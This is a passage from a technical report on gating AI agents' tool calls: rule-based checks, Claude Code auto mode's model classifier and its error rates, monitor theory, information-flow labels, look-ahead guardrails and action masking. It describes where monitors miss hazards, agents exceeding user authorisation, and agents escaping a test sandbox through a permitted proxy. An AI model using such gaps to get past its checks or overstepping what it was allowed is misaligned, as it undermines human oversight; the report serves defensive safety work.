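| Information flow | Data about other passengers never reaches the agent |
| User confirmation | The program itself asks the user before a cancellation |
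| Response template | The program shows a fixed summary after a cancellation |

Only five of the 93 needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking, the most demanding kinds of enforcement. The remaining requirements concerned things like tone, invented facts and common sense. For example, one airline rule tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. A developer could make this enforceable by allowing an offer only after the customer sends the single word "compensation", but that would be a different and less sensible rule.

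The 74% figure doesn't apply to coding agents. A language model wrote the hospital policy, and the other two policies came from benchmarks with unusually precise rules. Among 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, the researchers found only seven with verifiable requirements, and none gave a general set of such rules for agents with open-ended tools like a shell.

### Effects on safety and task success

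In the same study, agents without the checks often broke rules that were in their prompts. GPT-4o did so in 52% of airline tasks and GPT-5 in 20%. With the checks, both figures fell to zero, but this was guaranteed because the study used the same checks to define violations and to block them.

Task success, a more informative measure, rose from 36% to 48% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% for GPT-5, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-5's gains were significant with the in-car assistant, from 59% to 72%, and with the hospital tools, from 59% to 67%. The researchers attribute the gains to blocks that come with a reason, which stop the agent from finishing with a wrong action and give it another chance.

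Sankar and colleagues found no such gain with LeanGuard. Across five Qwen models on customer-service tasks, the success rate was 72.7% without the gate and 70.9% with it, a difference within the margin of error. The safety benefit was also modest, because there was little to prevent. In 1,390 episodes without the gate, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbade.

When the researchers ran Progent on the same tasks, it didn't reduce violations, and task success fell to 66.9%. Most of the remaining violations involved the state of a record or the order of steps, such as changing a phone line before identifying the customer. A policy that limits an agent to the tools and arguments a task needs can easily miss these violations, even if it works well against injected instructions.

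Permissions had a much larger effect in a second test of LeanGuard, in which the agent was allowed to read the customer's own records but not to write anything. The success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for direct attacks and from 53.1% to 12.5% for ordinary tasks. About half of the lost tasks came from a hospital setting where the gate blocked patient registration. On telecom tasks, which rarely require writing, success stayed at 75%.

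LeanGuard also blocked 2,728 general shell commands in this test because it couldn't determine what they would do, much as a conservative shield would block `make`.

Wang and colleagues tested rules on code by giving an agent 750 risky instructions, and report that 25 hand-written rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs. Their counts by category add up to 333 flagged programs out of the 422 that the agent tried to run, or 79%. The 90% figure seems to leave out 58 programs that didn't contain the requested flaw. The researchers also inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless (the matching numbers are a coincidence). Every instruction was risky, so the test doesn't measure how often the rules would wrongly block ordinary coding. For the simulated robot, the rules prevented all the hazardous tasks and reduced success on safe ones from 58.6% to 54.3%.

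### A language model as the approver

Auto mode in Claude Code replaces a person's approval with a model's. Anthropic introduced it because users were accepting 93% of prompts and tended to stop reading them. Actions pass through three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately, as do commands covered by the user's narrow allow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, since the user can review and reverse them later.
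3. Everything else goes to a classifier, here a language model with instructions for judging actions. This tier includes most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives only a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it processes the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second, which takes more compute, rarely runs.

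Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the agent's own explanations and all tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier that a deletion is safe, and injected text in a web page can't reach it directly. When the developers included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When they removed the user's messages as well, it missed fewer hazards but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

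The classifier doesn't see tool results, so if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

The classifier's rules are written in ordinary prose and have their own order of precedence. According to Anthropic's current documentation, hard blocks always apply, but a listed exception or a user's explicit request for the exact action overrides a soft block. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

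Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions:

| | False blocks in 10,000 real actions | Missed hazards in 52 real overeager actions | Missed hazards in 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The real actions came from Anthropic's employees. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged. It clears about 95% of the false alarms but also releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught.

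In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes) as consent to a force-push.

The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The default rules have also changed since the test. They originally blocked pushing straight to a project's main branch, but now allow it unless something else about the push looks dangerous.

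### Comparing rules with models

A deterministic rule always returns the same result for the same call and relevant records. Developers can test it in advance and trace each block to a line of the policy. A model's decision is harder to predict, and in auto mode it depends on everything the user has said so far.

Model-based classifiers can assess more kinds of actions than fixed rules can. If an agent writes a destructive script and then runs `python script.py`, a prefix rule checks only the second command. Auto mode's instructions tell the classifier to judge what the script does, which is possible because the transcript includes the earlier call that wrote the file. The classifier can also make a reasonable guess about a command that no rule's author anticipated. But it can't guarantee that it will catch a hazard, even one that a simple rule would catch every time.

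ShieldAgent, a system from 2025, combines the two approaches. It organises written safety rules into circuits, which link rules to the kinds of action they govern, and uses language models to find the relevant rules and carry out the checks. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* classes it with the model-based gates because it relies on language models for these steps. The model may fail to retrieve a rule, so even a precise rule is not guaranteed to be enforced.

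Rules also need much less computation than classifiers. AgentSpec's checks take about 3 milliseconds for a coding agent whose average run lasts 25 seconds, while a classifier needs a language-model call for each action it checks. Most of the work with rules is in writing them and keeping them up to date. The two work well together. Claude Code, for example, uses deny rules for actions that must never run and a classifier for cases that need interpretation.

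### From deployment to training

Developers built nearly all of these gates for deployment. The tests of AgentSpec, Progent, LeanGuard, auto mode and the six kinds of check all used agents that had already finished training, so they don't show what happens when a model is trained with a gate in place.

Training would require far more checks. If Amazon's 3.1 million episodes had contained 100 gated calls each, the gate would have run 310 million checks. At AgentSpec's speed, these would take one processor about ten days, a trivial load when spread over a cluster. Auto mode would need at least 310 million calls to a language model.

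Small error rates also add up over long episodes. With a false-block rate of 0.4% and independent errors, an episode with 100 gated calls has a 33% chance of at least one false block. Real hazards may be much rarer than false blocks. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), auto mode's figures would imply about 40 false blocks for each dangerous action, and roughly 98% of its blocks would be mistakes. At that rate, a trainer who penalised every block would mostly penalise harmless actions.

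A gate that varies between attempts also makes it unfair to compare them as a group. If a model writes a separate policy for each attempt, as Progent could, one attempt may fail because its policy was stricter, and the update would wrongly penalise the agent's behaviour. Writing one policy per task and sharing it across the group would reduce the problem.

Auto mode also relies on the user's messages to determine what the agent may do. In a typical coding task, the only user message is the issue, and a report about 29 February contains no information about whether the agent may delete `build`. Trainers would have to write the permissions into the task or accept more false blocks. They would also need to measure the error rates repeatedly, because the published rates are for actions proposed by particular finished agents, and training changes which actions an agent proposes.

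## Which hazards do fixed command rules miss?

A fixed command rule is a function $f(a)$ that returns "run" or "block" based only on the text of the proposed action $a$. Whether the action does harm often also depends on the state $s$ of the machine and whatever it connects to, and on the history $h$ of earlier actions and results in the episode. A gate that takes state and history into account computes $f(s,h,a)$.

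A fixed rule $f(a)$ returns the same answer for a command in every situation, even if the command is harmless in one and harmful in another. Allowing the command misses the hazard when it is harmful, and blocking it causes a false block when it is harmless. A better pattern can catch `rm -r -f` as well as `rm -rf`, but it cannot distinguish harmful from harmless uses of the same command.

### The same command in two situations

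The command `rm -rf build/*` empties the folder `build`, which is usually harmless. But `build` may be a symbolic link, an entry in the file system that redirects to another folder. If someone has pointed it at a folder that the whole team shares, the shell follows the link and the command deletes the team's files. (Without the slash and asterisk, it would delete only the link.)

Database migrations have the same problem. A migration is a script that changes how a database is organised, for example by removing a column that the program no longer uses. Such scripts often take the database's address from an environment variable, a setting stored outside the command. Running `./migrate.sh` destroys some made-up records if the variable points at the test database, but customers' data if a colleague left it pointing at the production database.

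If an environment variable sets which database a script uses, a rule that checks only the command text can miss that information. A developer can sometimes fix this by making the script ignore the variable and require the user to type `--database test`. An ordinary allow rule is then enough, but this works only for scripts the developer controls.

### Permitted steps with a harmful total

Rules that check each command separately miss cases where every step is acceptable but the total is not. Suppose a user gives an agent $50 to spend. A rule that caps each payment at $50 allows three payments of $20, which total $60. Lowering the cap to $10 blocks a single legitimate payment of $20 and still allows six payments of $10, which also total $60. If a rule permits a payment of $n$ dollars, the agent can exceed the budget by repeating it $\lfloor 50/n \rfloor + 1$ times, so a per-command rule can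 protect the budget only by forbidding all payments.

A small automaton does the job. It stores the total $c$, which starts at zero, and updates it at each payment:

$$\delta(c,\ \text{pay}(n)) = \begin{cases} c+n & \text{if } c+n \le 50 \\ \text{block, leaving } c \text{ unchanged} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a gate limits total spending to $50 and an agent attempts three payments of $20, the gate allows the first two and blocks the third. It would still permit a payment of $10, since the total so far is $40. An automaton that tracks this total in whole cents needs 5,001 states, but in practice the gate can store the total as one number.

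Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes a policy that forbids sending any message after reading a file. Its automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and allows sending only in the first. An agent could need this kind of rule even without any bad intent. It might open a configuration file containing a password while investigating a failed connection, then paste its notes into a public bug report twenty commands later.

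### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's paper is the standard account of this approach's limits. It covers execution monitors, which observe a program's steps one at a time and stop the program when the next step would break a policy. An action gate with a memory is an execution monitor, and the agent is the program it monitors. The argument doesn't depend on how the program chooses its steps, so it applies to a language model as well as to ordinary software.

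Schneider treats a policy $\mathcal{P}$ as a condition on the set $\Pi$ of all runs that a program could produce. A monitor can enforce the policy only if there is a test $\hat{P}$ for single runs that meets three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathcal{P}(\Pi) \iff \hat{P}(\sigma) \text{ for every run } \sigma \in \Pi\\
&\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \implies \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma) \text{ for every continuation } \sigma\\
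&\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \implies \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i]) \text{ for some finite } i
\end{aligned}$$

The top condition requires that each run pass or fail on its own, since a monitor observes only the run in progress. The middle condition requires that nothing later can repair a bad beginning. A monitor can't let a bad beginning pass, because the program might stop before repairing it. The bottom condition requires that every bad run already be bad after finitely many steps. Together these conditions define the safety properties, which are also the class that shields enforce.

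The budget meets all three conditions. Basin (2012) notes that history-based access-control policies in general do too. A rule that the agent must eventually restart any server it stops does not meet them all, because a run in which the server is down could always continue with a restart.

Adding a deadline to a rule helps only partly, because the gate still can't make the agent act. A gate can enforce "the server never stays down for more than ten commands" by blocking everything except a restart once the limit is reached. If the agent then gives up, the server stays down without the rule being broken. In Schneider's equivalent example, a monitor can forbid a seller who has taken a customer's money to do anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver. If the deadline is in seconds, the gate can't enforce even the formal rule, since it can't stop time from passing.

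Returning a denial message and letting the program continue doesn't expand the set of policies a monitor can enforce. But several monitors running side by side enforce all of their policies, so a developer can write the budget and the file rule as separate automata.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

A gate can change an agent's actions as well as stop the agent. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) analyse four kinds of monitor by what they can do to a sequence of actions. Truncation automata can only end the run. Suppression automata can also drop single actions, insertion automata can add actions, and edit automata can do both.

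The main example is a market in which anyone who takes $n$ apples must pay for $n$ apples, either before or after taking them. Taking the apples first violates the policy only until the customer pays, so the policy is not a safety property. An edit automaton withholds the take action until the customer pays, then releases both actions together. If the customer takes apples and then does something other than pay, the automaton issues a warning and ends the run.

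The same technique works for any property that a program can check on a finite run. The automaton withholds all actions until the whole sequence so far satisfies the policy, then releases them.

This works only if the actions can wait. Ligatti and colleagues define a stricter standard, precise enforcement, in which each action of a legitimate run must go through before the monitor considers the next one. They recommend it for interactive programs, where an action has to return a value before the program can continue. A coding agent is such a program, since it reads the output of one command before writing the next. Under this standard, if the agent may attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds of automaton enforce exactly the safety properties. When a sequence is bad now but might become good, the monitor has to change it immediately. If the sequence does become good, the monitor has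 already interfered with a legitimate run.

Some agent actions can be delayed. An agent rarely needs an immediate result from sending an email, so the harness can queue its emails and send them at the end of the episode. Amazon's trainer in effect does this with file edits, because only the patch leaves the first sandbox.

Ligatti and colleagues also show that monitors can enforce more when something else guarantees a repair. In their example, every program contains extra code that closes its open resources on exit, so the monitor can safely allow a program to open them. Similarly, if the harness restarts every stopped server at the end of an episode, the gate can let the agent stop a server.

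Inserting commands works well for precautions that are harmless to repeat. A gate could add a backup before each deletion, and if the agent has already made a backup, the second one only uses extra disk space.

### Why the text of a script is not enough

Each action so far has had a clear effect given the situation. The effect of `python cleanup.py` also depends on what the script does. The gate can read the script, which helps, but as with `make`, this can't settle every case.

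No checker can decide, for every script, whether running it would ever delete the folder `data`. For any program $Q$ that leaves `data` alone, we can write a script that runs $Q$ and then deletes the folder. The script deletes `data` exactly when $Q$ finishes, so a checker that could decide this for every script would also decide whether $Q$ finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider make the same point in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), using a policy that forbids programs from writing to a disk's boot sector, which a computer reads when it starts.

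The proof shows that no checker can classify every program correctly, but a checker can still classify many correctly, and it can avoid missing any hazards by rejecting every program it can't decide. Hamlen and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that programs must eventually finish. A checker could enforce the rule by accepting only programs that finish within 100 steps, though it would also reject every program that finishes later.

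Fixed command rules can miss a script's hazards because much of what determines its result often isn't in the script. For example, a cleanup script may read its list of folders from another file or download it.

Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor doesn't have to predict whether a program will do something forbidden, because it can wait until the forbidden event is about to happen. But it must be able to observe that event. A gate in the harness receives one action, `python cleanup.py`, and the script's thousands of file operations then bypass it. The operating system can check each operation, and Schneider explains that this adds little overhead because programs already hand control to the operating system whenever they use a file. However, the operating system receives only a file path and an operation, so it lacks the information about the task needed to judge whether a deletion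 makes sense.

### What a permitted service can reach

A rule that allows a command also allows whatever a service does in response to it. For example, a company's build server might publish one branch to the public website whenever someone updates that branch. A rule that lets the agent push to the branch then also lets it change the website, although the website appears in neither the rule nor the command.

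An allowlist covers only the systems an agent can act on directly, but the agent can also reach whatever those systems can act on, and so on down the chain. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) draws this lesson from a July 2026 incident in which agents left an OpenAI test environment through a permitted package proxy, a server that fetches software for machines without internet access. GitLab recommends restricting the proxy's own connections to the software registries it serves and blocking the functions that a build job never uses. This is a vendor's advice and comes without measurements, but the reasoning is sound. No rule about the agent's commands can replace these restrictions, because the permissions that matter are on another machine.

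### Tracking state and history

One remedy is to give the gate the information it lacks, by having it resolve links before a deletion, look up the database address before a migration, and keep a ledger of payments. LeanGuard's requirements already use records and history this way, and the shield in *MENTOR* also plans ahead over tool names.

A ledger must record every relevant action to be reliable. Schneider warns that a rule about sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, and some of these may be hard to find. Similarly, a script that makes payments in a loop would bypass a budget ledger that counts only calls to the payment tool. Keeping the ledger at the payment service, which every payment must go through, solves this.

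The record must also be accurate. If the connection fails during a payment, it may be unclear whether the money left the account. Counting the payment could block a legitimate purchase later, and ignoring it could let the agent overspend. Links and settings can also change after the gate checks them but before the command runs. The monitored program must not be able to alter the monitor, as Schneider and Ligatti et al. both stress, so the ledger can't be a file in the agent's sandbox.

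In agentic reinforcement learning, each attempt needs its own spending ledger, starting from zero, so that attempts within a group are compared fairly. The denial message should also include the remaining budget. Otherwise, when the model repeats a payment that succeeded earlier in the episode and is refused, nothing in its context explains why.

### Dry runs

Another remedy is to find out what a command would do before running it on anything valuable. Some programs have a built-in option for this, such as `git clean -n`, which lists the files that `git clean` would delete. For an arbitrary script, the gate can run it in a copy of the sandbox and compare the files before and after.

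A dry run is consistent with the undecidability proof because it only shows what the script does with particular inputs within a time limit. Hamlen and colleagues count such bounded simulations as static analysis, the checking of a program before it runs. The result applies to the real run only if the copied environment matches the original in every respect that affects the script. A copy of the project folder alone, for instance, would lack the shared folder that `build` points to.

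Databases vary in how well they support dry runs. PostgreSQL can run most migrations inside a transaction, so the gate can inspect the result and undo it, whereas MySQL saves most changes to a database's structure immediately. Payments and emails to outsiders have no dry run unless the service provides a test mode. Dry runs also roughly double the execution time of each command they cover, and someone still has to decide what counts as harm.

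### Labels on data

Information-flow policies restrict where information may go. They would cover the agent that pastes a password into a bug report, but they are harder to enforce than a budget. Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary file and then posts the number 7. This run alone doesn't show whether the 7 came from the file, because the answer depends on whether the agent would still have posted 7 in another run where the file had different contents.

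Information flow therefore fails the first of Schneider's conditions, so no monitor can enforce it exactly. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that blocks leaks along with some harmless behaviour. For example, "no message after reading a file" would stop the agent from leaking the salaries, but also from reporting that the tests passed.

Labels are a more refined version of the same idea. Each piece of data has a label, such as public (0) or confidential (1), and anything computed from several inputs takes the strictest label among them:

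$$L(y) = \max_i L(x_i)$$

The gate blocks an action if the label on the action's data is stricter than the destination permits. In an ordinary program the gate can be selective, because the sum of two public numbers stays public even if the program has also opened a confidential file.

The labels lose most of their selectivity with a language model. The model generates each word from its entire context, so once the salary file is in the context, the formula marks everything the model writes afterwards as confidential. The labels then block the same messages as the two-state automaton.

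To make labels more useful, a developer has to keep confidential text away from the model. The harness could store the salary report under a placeholder such as `report_1`. The model would write a command to send `report_1` to the accountant, and the gate would check the label without the model reading the report. This works only when the agent can do its job by passing the data along without reading it.

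Hamlen and colleagues describe a related case, in which programs must behave as if a secret file didn't exist. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. But it is easy to enforce by rewriting the program so that directory listings omit the file. For an agent, the equivalent is to leave the file out of the sandbox. This should usually be possible in training, since the trainer can replace real salaries with invented ones. All of this rests on theory about programs in general, and neither Schneider nor Hamlen and colleagues tested labels on a language-model agent.

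### Guardrails that look ahead

A gate that tracks state can still intervene too late. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that makes this easy to check by hand. A shopping cart holds seven items costing $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. An agent may remove at most five, and the total at checkout must not exceed $50.

The unguarded agent, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, removed the $68.50 item, then the $23.95 one, then the $14.47 one. Each removal lowered the total, so a rule that compared the cart before and after each one would have approved all three. But the third removal made failure certain, because with two removals left, the agent's best option was to keep the $16.99 and $34.00 items, for a total of $50.99. It finished at $118.98.

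Pandya and colleagues' guardrail, ReGuard, is a post-shield that learns which situations are beyond rescue instead of computing them. The designer supplies a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative when the system has failed and otherwise measures the distance to failure. For the cart it is the budget minus the total. As Pandya and colleagues emphasise, this defines failure by outcomes, such as a bank balance, and not by the text of the agent's actions. The safety value of a situation is

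$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

Here $z$ summarizes the text observations and actions so far, and $\pi$ ranges over the available policies. $V(z)$ measures how close the system ever comes to failure under the policy that keeps it farthest from failure. If $V(z)$ is negative, failure is unavoidable. The situations with $V(z) \ge 0$ correspond to the winning region $W$ of a shield.

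ReGuard estimates the value of each possible action by reinforcement learning, using the update

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\}$$

where $s'$ and $z'$ are the state and summary after the action, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes the learning converge. The minimum passes a later failure back to the action that made it unavoidable. In use, the gate runs the agent's action if its $Q$ is positive, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest $Q$.

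The guardrail itself is a small language model with 1 billion parameters. In the main test it steered a simulated car around obstacles from a written description of the scene, choosing left, right or straight on at each step. The comparison covered several controllers, each steering the whole way:

| Controller | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, with the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
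| Trained on single actions, with accurate safety labels | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on single actions, with a language model as judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained on the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, untrained on the task | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The most useful comparison here is between the two controllers trained on single actions, which differ in the source of their labels. Success fell from 81.9% to 44.4% when the labels came from a language model's judgments instead of accurate information about consequences. The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative because ReGuard had trained on the task and GPT-5 hadn't.

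As a gate, ReGuard rarely raised false alarms, rejecting only about 1% of the actions from which the best possible driver could still have recovered. It was much worse at recognising danger, flagging only 56% of the actions from which its own substitute steering later failed to save the car. Pandya and colleagues explain that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover.

ReGuard was also tested with three Llama models of different sizes, against a classifier in the style of LlamaGuard, an existing safety filter. The classifier was trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. It stopped the simulation when it detected danger, which gave it the lowest failure rate but a success rate no higher than with no guard. Adding a recovery policy to the classifier didn't help much, because it was usually too late to steer away when a crash was one step away. ReGuard had the highest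 success rate with all three models.

In a third test, the ReGuard guardrail gave spoken-style advice to a driver simulated by another language model. Success rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that responded only to urgent warnings, it rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. But the prompt already contained the correct steering direction, so the test mostly measured how persuasively ReGuard could phrase it.

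The shopping results are weaker. ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, only two more than the unguarded 8-billion-parameter Llama and the same number as GPT-4o. Seven items also allow only 128 possible carts, so a short program could solve the game exactly and give a guarantee, which a learned estimate can't.

All three tests are small simulated problems, and the guarded agents had already finished training. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that gives reliable information about outcomes, and that each guardrail covers one fixed definition of failure. A disposable sandbox could provide some of that information for a coding agent, since the trainer can compare the files before and after each episode. But the margin function would also have to reflect whether anyone needed the deleted files, and the sandbox doesn't contain that information.

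## Can unsafe tool calls be removed before the model samples them?

A developer can remove some unsafe calls by setting their probability to zero before the model samples. This technique, called action masking, is common in game-playing agents because the rules of a strategy game forbid most combinations of unit, order and target at any given moment.

### Masking a fixed list of actions

When the actions form a fixed list, the policy network computes a score $l_i$, called a logit, for each action $a_i$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A mask $m_i$, which is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, changes the formula to

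$$\pi'_\theta(a_i \mid s) = \frac{m_i\, e^{l_i}}{\sum_j m_j\, e^{l_j}}$$

When every $m_i$ is 1, this is the ordinary softmax policy $\pi_\theta$. Otherwise, it gives forbidden actions zero probability and scales up the permitted actions' probabilities by the same factor so that they sum to 1. Programmers usually get the same effect by replacing the logits of forbidden actions with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$.

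Huang and Ontañón (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that policy-gradient training still works even though the mask comes from outside the network. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy $\pi'_\theta$ is a differentiable function of the weights, and the policy gradient theorem gives a valid update for it.

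Huang and Ontañón give an example with four equally likely actions, in which the agent samples the first and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient with respect to the four logits is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). With the third action masked, it is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). The gradient for the masked action's logit is zero, so this update doesn't teach the policy to avoid that action. Performance fell when they removed the mask after training.

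### Masks compared with penalties

In games, the alternative to removing invalid actions is to let the agent try them and subtract a penalty for each. Huang and Ontañón compared the two approaches in a simplified real-time strategy game, where a worker earns one point for harvesting a resource and another for carrying it home. Larger maps give the agent more squares to choose from when it selects a unit, but usually only two squares hold a unit it can use. The researchers tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and averaged each result over four runs.

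| Map | Chance that a random square holds a usable unit | Return with masking | Best return with any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 |
| 10×10 | 2% | 40 | 0.5 |
| 16×16 | 0.8% | 40 | 1 |
| 24×24 | 0.35% | 40 | 0.5 |

Masked agents found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time on every map. On the 10×10 map, agents penalized for invalid actions needed between 1.6% and 3.4%, and they never learned the task. Large penalties also seemed to stop agents from exploring. On the smallest map, a penalty of 1 eliminated invalid actions, but the agent's return was zero.

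Masking would probably help a language model less. The game agents began with random weights, so nearly everything they tried was invalid, whereas a pretrained model already writes mostly valid tool calls. Invalid moves in the game were also harmless, so the experiment supports masking as a way to speed up learning but doesn't test whether it prevents damage.

The game also shows why masks get harder to write as actions get more complicated. Each order has eight parts, which can combine in about 3 billion ways on the largest map. The agent chooses each part separately, which needs only 1,188 logits. Huang and Ontañón masked only two of the parts, so the agent could still combine allowed parts into an invalid order.

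### From actions to tokens

A language model writes a tool call as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A mask on its tool calls therefore has to act on tokens, which is called constrained decoding. The developer describes the permitted calls in a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text. This one lets an agent list any of three folders but delete only one of them:

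```
call   ::= "list(" any ")" | "delete(" "build" ")"
any    ::= "src" | "build" | "shared"
```

After each token, a program called a parser works out which tokens could come next. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines this set formally. If $x$ is the text so far, $\mathcal{V}$ the model's vocabulary and $L$ the set of permitted texts, the valid tokens are

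$$c(x) = \{\, v \in \mathcal{V} : \text{there is a } y \text{ such that } xvy \in L \,\}$$

A token is valid if some continuation would complete a permitted call. If `build` is the only argument that `delete` may take, the only valid tokens after `delete(` are those that begin or complete `build`. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and samples from the valid ones.

The method needs the probability of every possible next token. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that commercial services such as OpenAI's didn't provide all of these probabilities. A trainer has access to them because it runs the model itself.

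### Why masking tokens differs from choosing among safe calls

Ideally, a masked model would choose among the permitted calls in the same proportions as the unmasked model. Masking one token at a time doesn't achieve this. Suppose that the unmasked model begins with `delete` 60% of the time and `list` 40% of the time, and that after `delete` it chooses `shared` 99% of the time and `build` 1% (invented numbers). If only deleting `shared` is forbidden, the permitted calls have a total probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.406, and deleting `build` accounts for 0.006/0.406, or about 1.5%, of that. Masking one token at a time raises this share to 60%, because the model still begins with `delete` 60% of the time and must then choose `build`.

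The token mask gives a different result. It allows `delete` as the first token because `delete(build)` is a permitted call. It then removes `shared`, so the model has to write `build`. The masked model deletes `build` 60% of the time, about 40 times as often as it should.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact formula for the probability of a token $v$ after the text $x$, on the condition that the finished call is permitted:

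$$p(v \mid x, \text{permitted}) = p(v \mid x)\,\frac{h(xv)}{h(x)}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from $x$, would end with a permitted call. In the example it is 0.01 after `delete`, 1 after `list` and 0.406 at the start. A token mask checks only whether $h$ is above zero, so it treats 0.01 and 1 alike.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* using Mixtral, an open language model. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. When they added a grammar that accepts only `00000` and any five-digit string beginning with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%, because the grammar forced the model to write four more zeros whenever it began with 0.

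The guarantee still holds, since every call the model produces is on the permitted list. But permitted calls aren't always sensible, and a mask can cause an agent to make a deletion that it would hardly ever have made without the mask.

Rejection sampling avoids the distortion. The program lets the model write freely, discards any output that breaks the rules, and tries again. This takes $1/h$ attempts on average, with $h$ measured from the start of the call, or about 2.5 attempts in the example. It becomes impractical when permitted outputs are rare. An agent's harness, though, could redraw whole tool calls before running any of them. It would then only need to check finished calls, and that check is much easier to write than one for half-finished calls.

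Park and colleagues also propose ASAp, which starts as ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removed along each path. After sampling `00000` once, it rarely takes that path again, because the path had almost no permitted probability. Over many samples, the results converge to the correct distribution, but with only one sample ASAp does no better than a plain mask. Agents would mostly have only one sample per context, because the context in the middle of an episode seldom occurs twice.

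### When the trainer ignores the mask

Masking can also corrupt the training update if the trainer computes action probabilities without the mask. Suppose an unsafe action has probability 0.5 and two safe actions, A and B, have 0.3 and 0.2. The mask changes these probabilities to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. If the model samples A, the trainer records a probability of 0.3 for an action that the model sampled with probability 0.6.

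The two probabilities differ by a factor $Z_\theta$, the total probability that the unmasked model gives to permitted actions, which is 0.5 here. In logarithms,

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \log \pi'_\theta(a \mid s) + \log Z_\theta(s)$$

A trainer that uses $\pi_\theta$ therefore adds a gradient term that pushes the total probability of permitted actions up after a success and down after a failure. The table shows the push on each logit after the model samples A, with an advantage of +1 for a success and −1 for a failure.

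| | Unsafe action | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, trainer uses the mask | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Success, trainer ignores the mask | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Failure, trainer uses the mask | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Failure, trainer ignores the mask | +0.5 | −0.7 | +0.2 |

After a failure, the trainer that ignores the mask makes the unsafe action more likely, although the model never took it. Nobody would notice this while the mask is in place. At the start of an episode, these errors cancel because all attempts in a group share the same context and their advantages add up to zero, but they stop cancelling once the attempts diverge.

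A different error arises when the trainer compares masked with unmasked probabilities. Trainers often make several updates from one batch of episodes, so the policy being updated moves away from the one that produced the episodes. To correct for this, they weight each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Before any update, the ratio should be 1. If the old probability includes the mask and the new one doesn't, a token with a masked probability of 0.6 and an unmasked probability of 0.3 starts with a ratio of 0.5.

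A common training objective, used in both Huang and Ontañón's experiments and DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, limits the effect of this ratio:

$$\min\big(r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clip function keeps $r$ between 0.8 and 1.2. For a successful attempt with $r = 0.5$, the minimum is $0.5\hat{A}$, so the token counts for half as much as it should. For a failed attempt with the same $r$, the minimum is $0.8\hat{A}$, which is a constant, so the token contributes no gradient. On the first update, this happens at every token of a failed attempt where the mask removed more than 20% of the probability.

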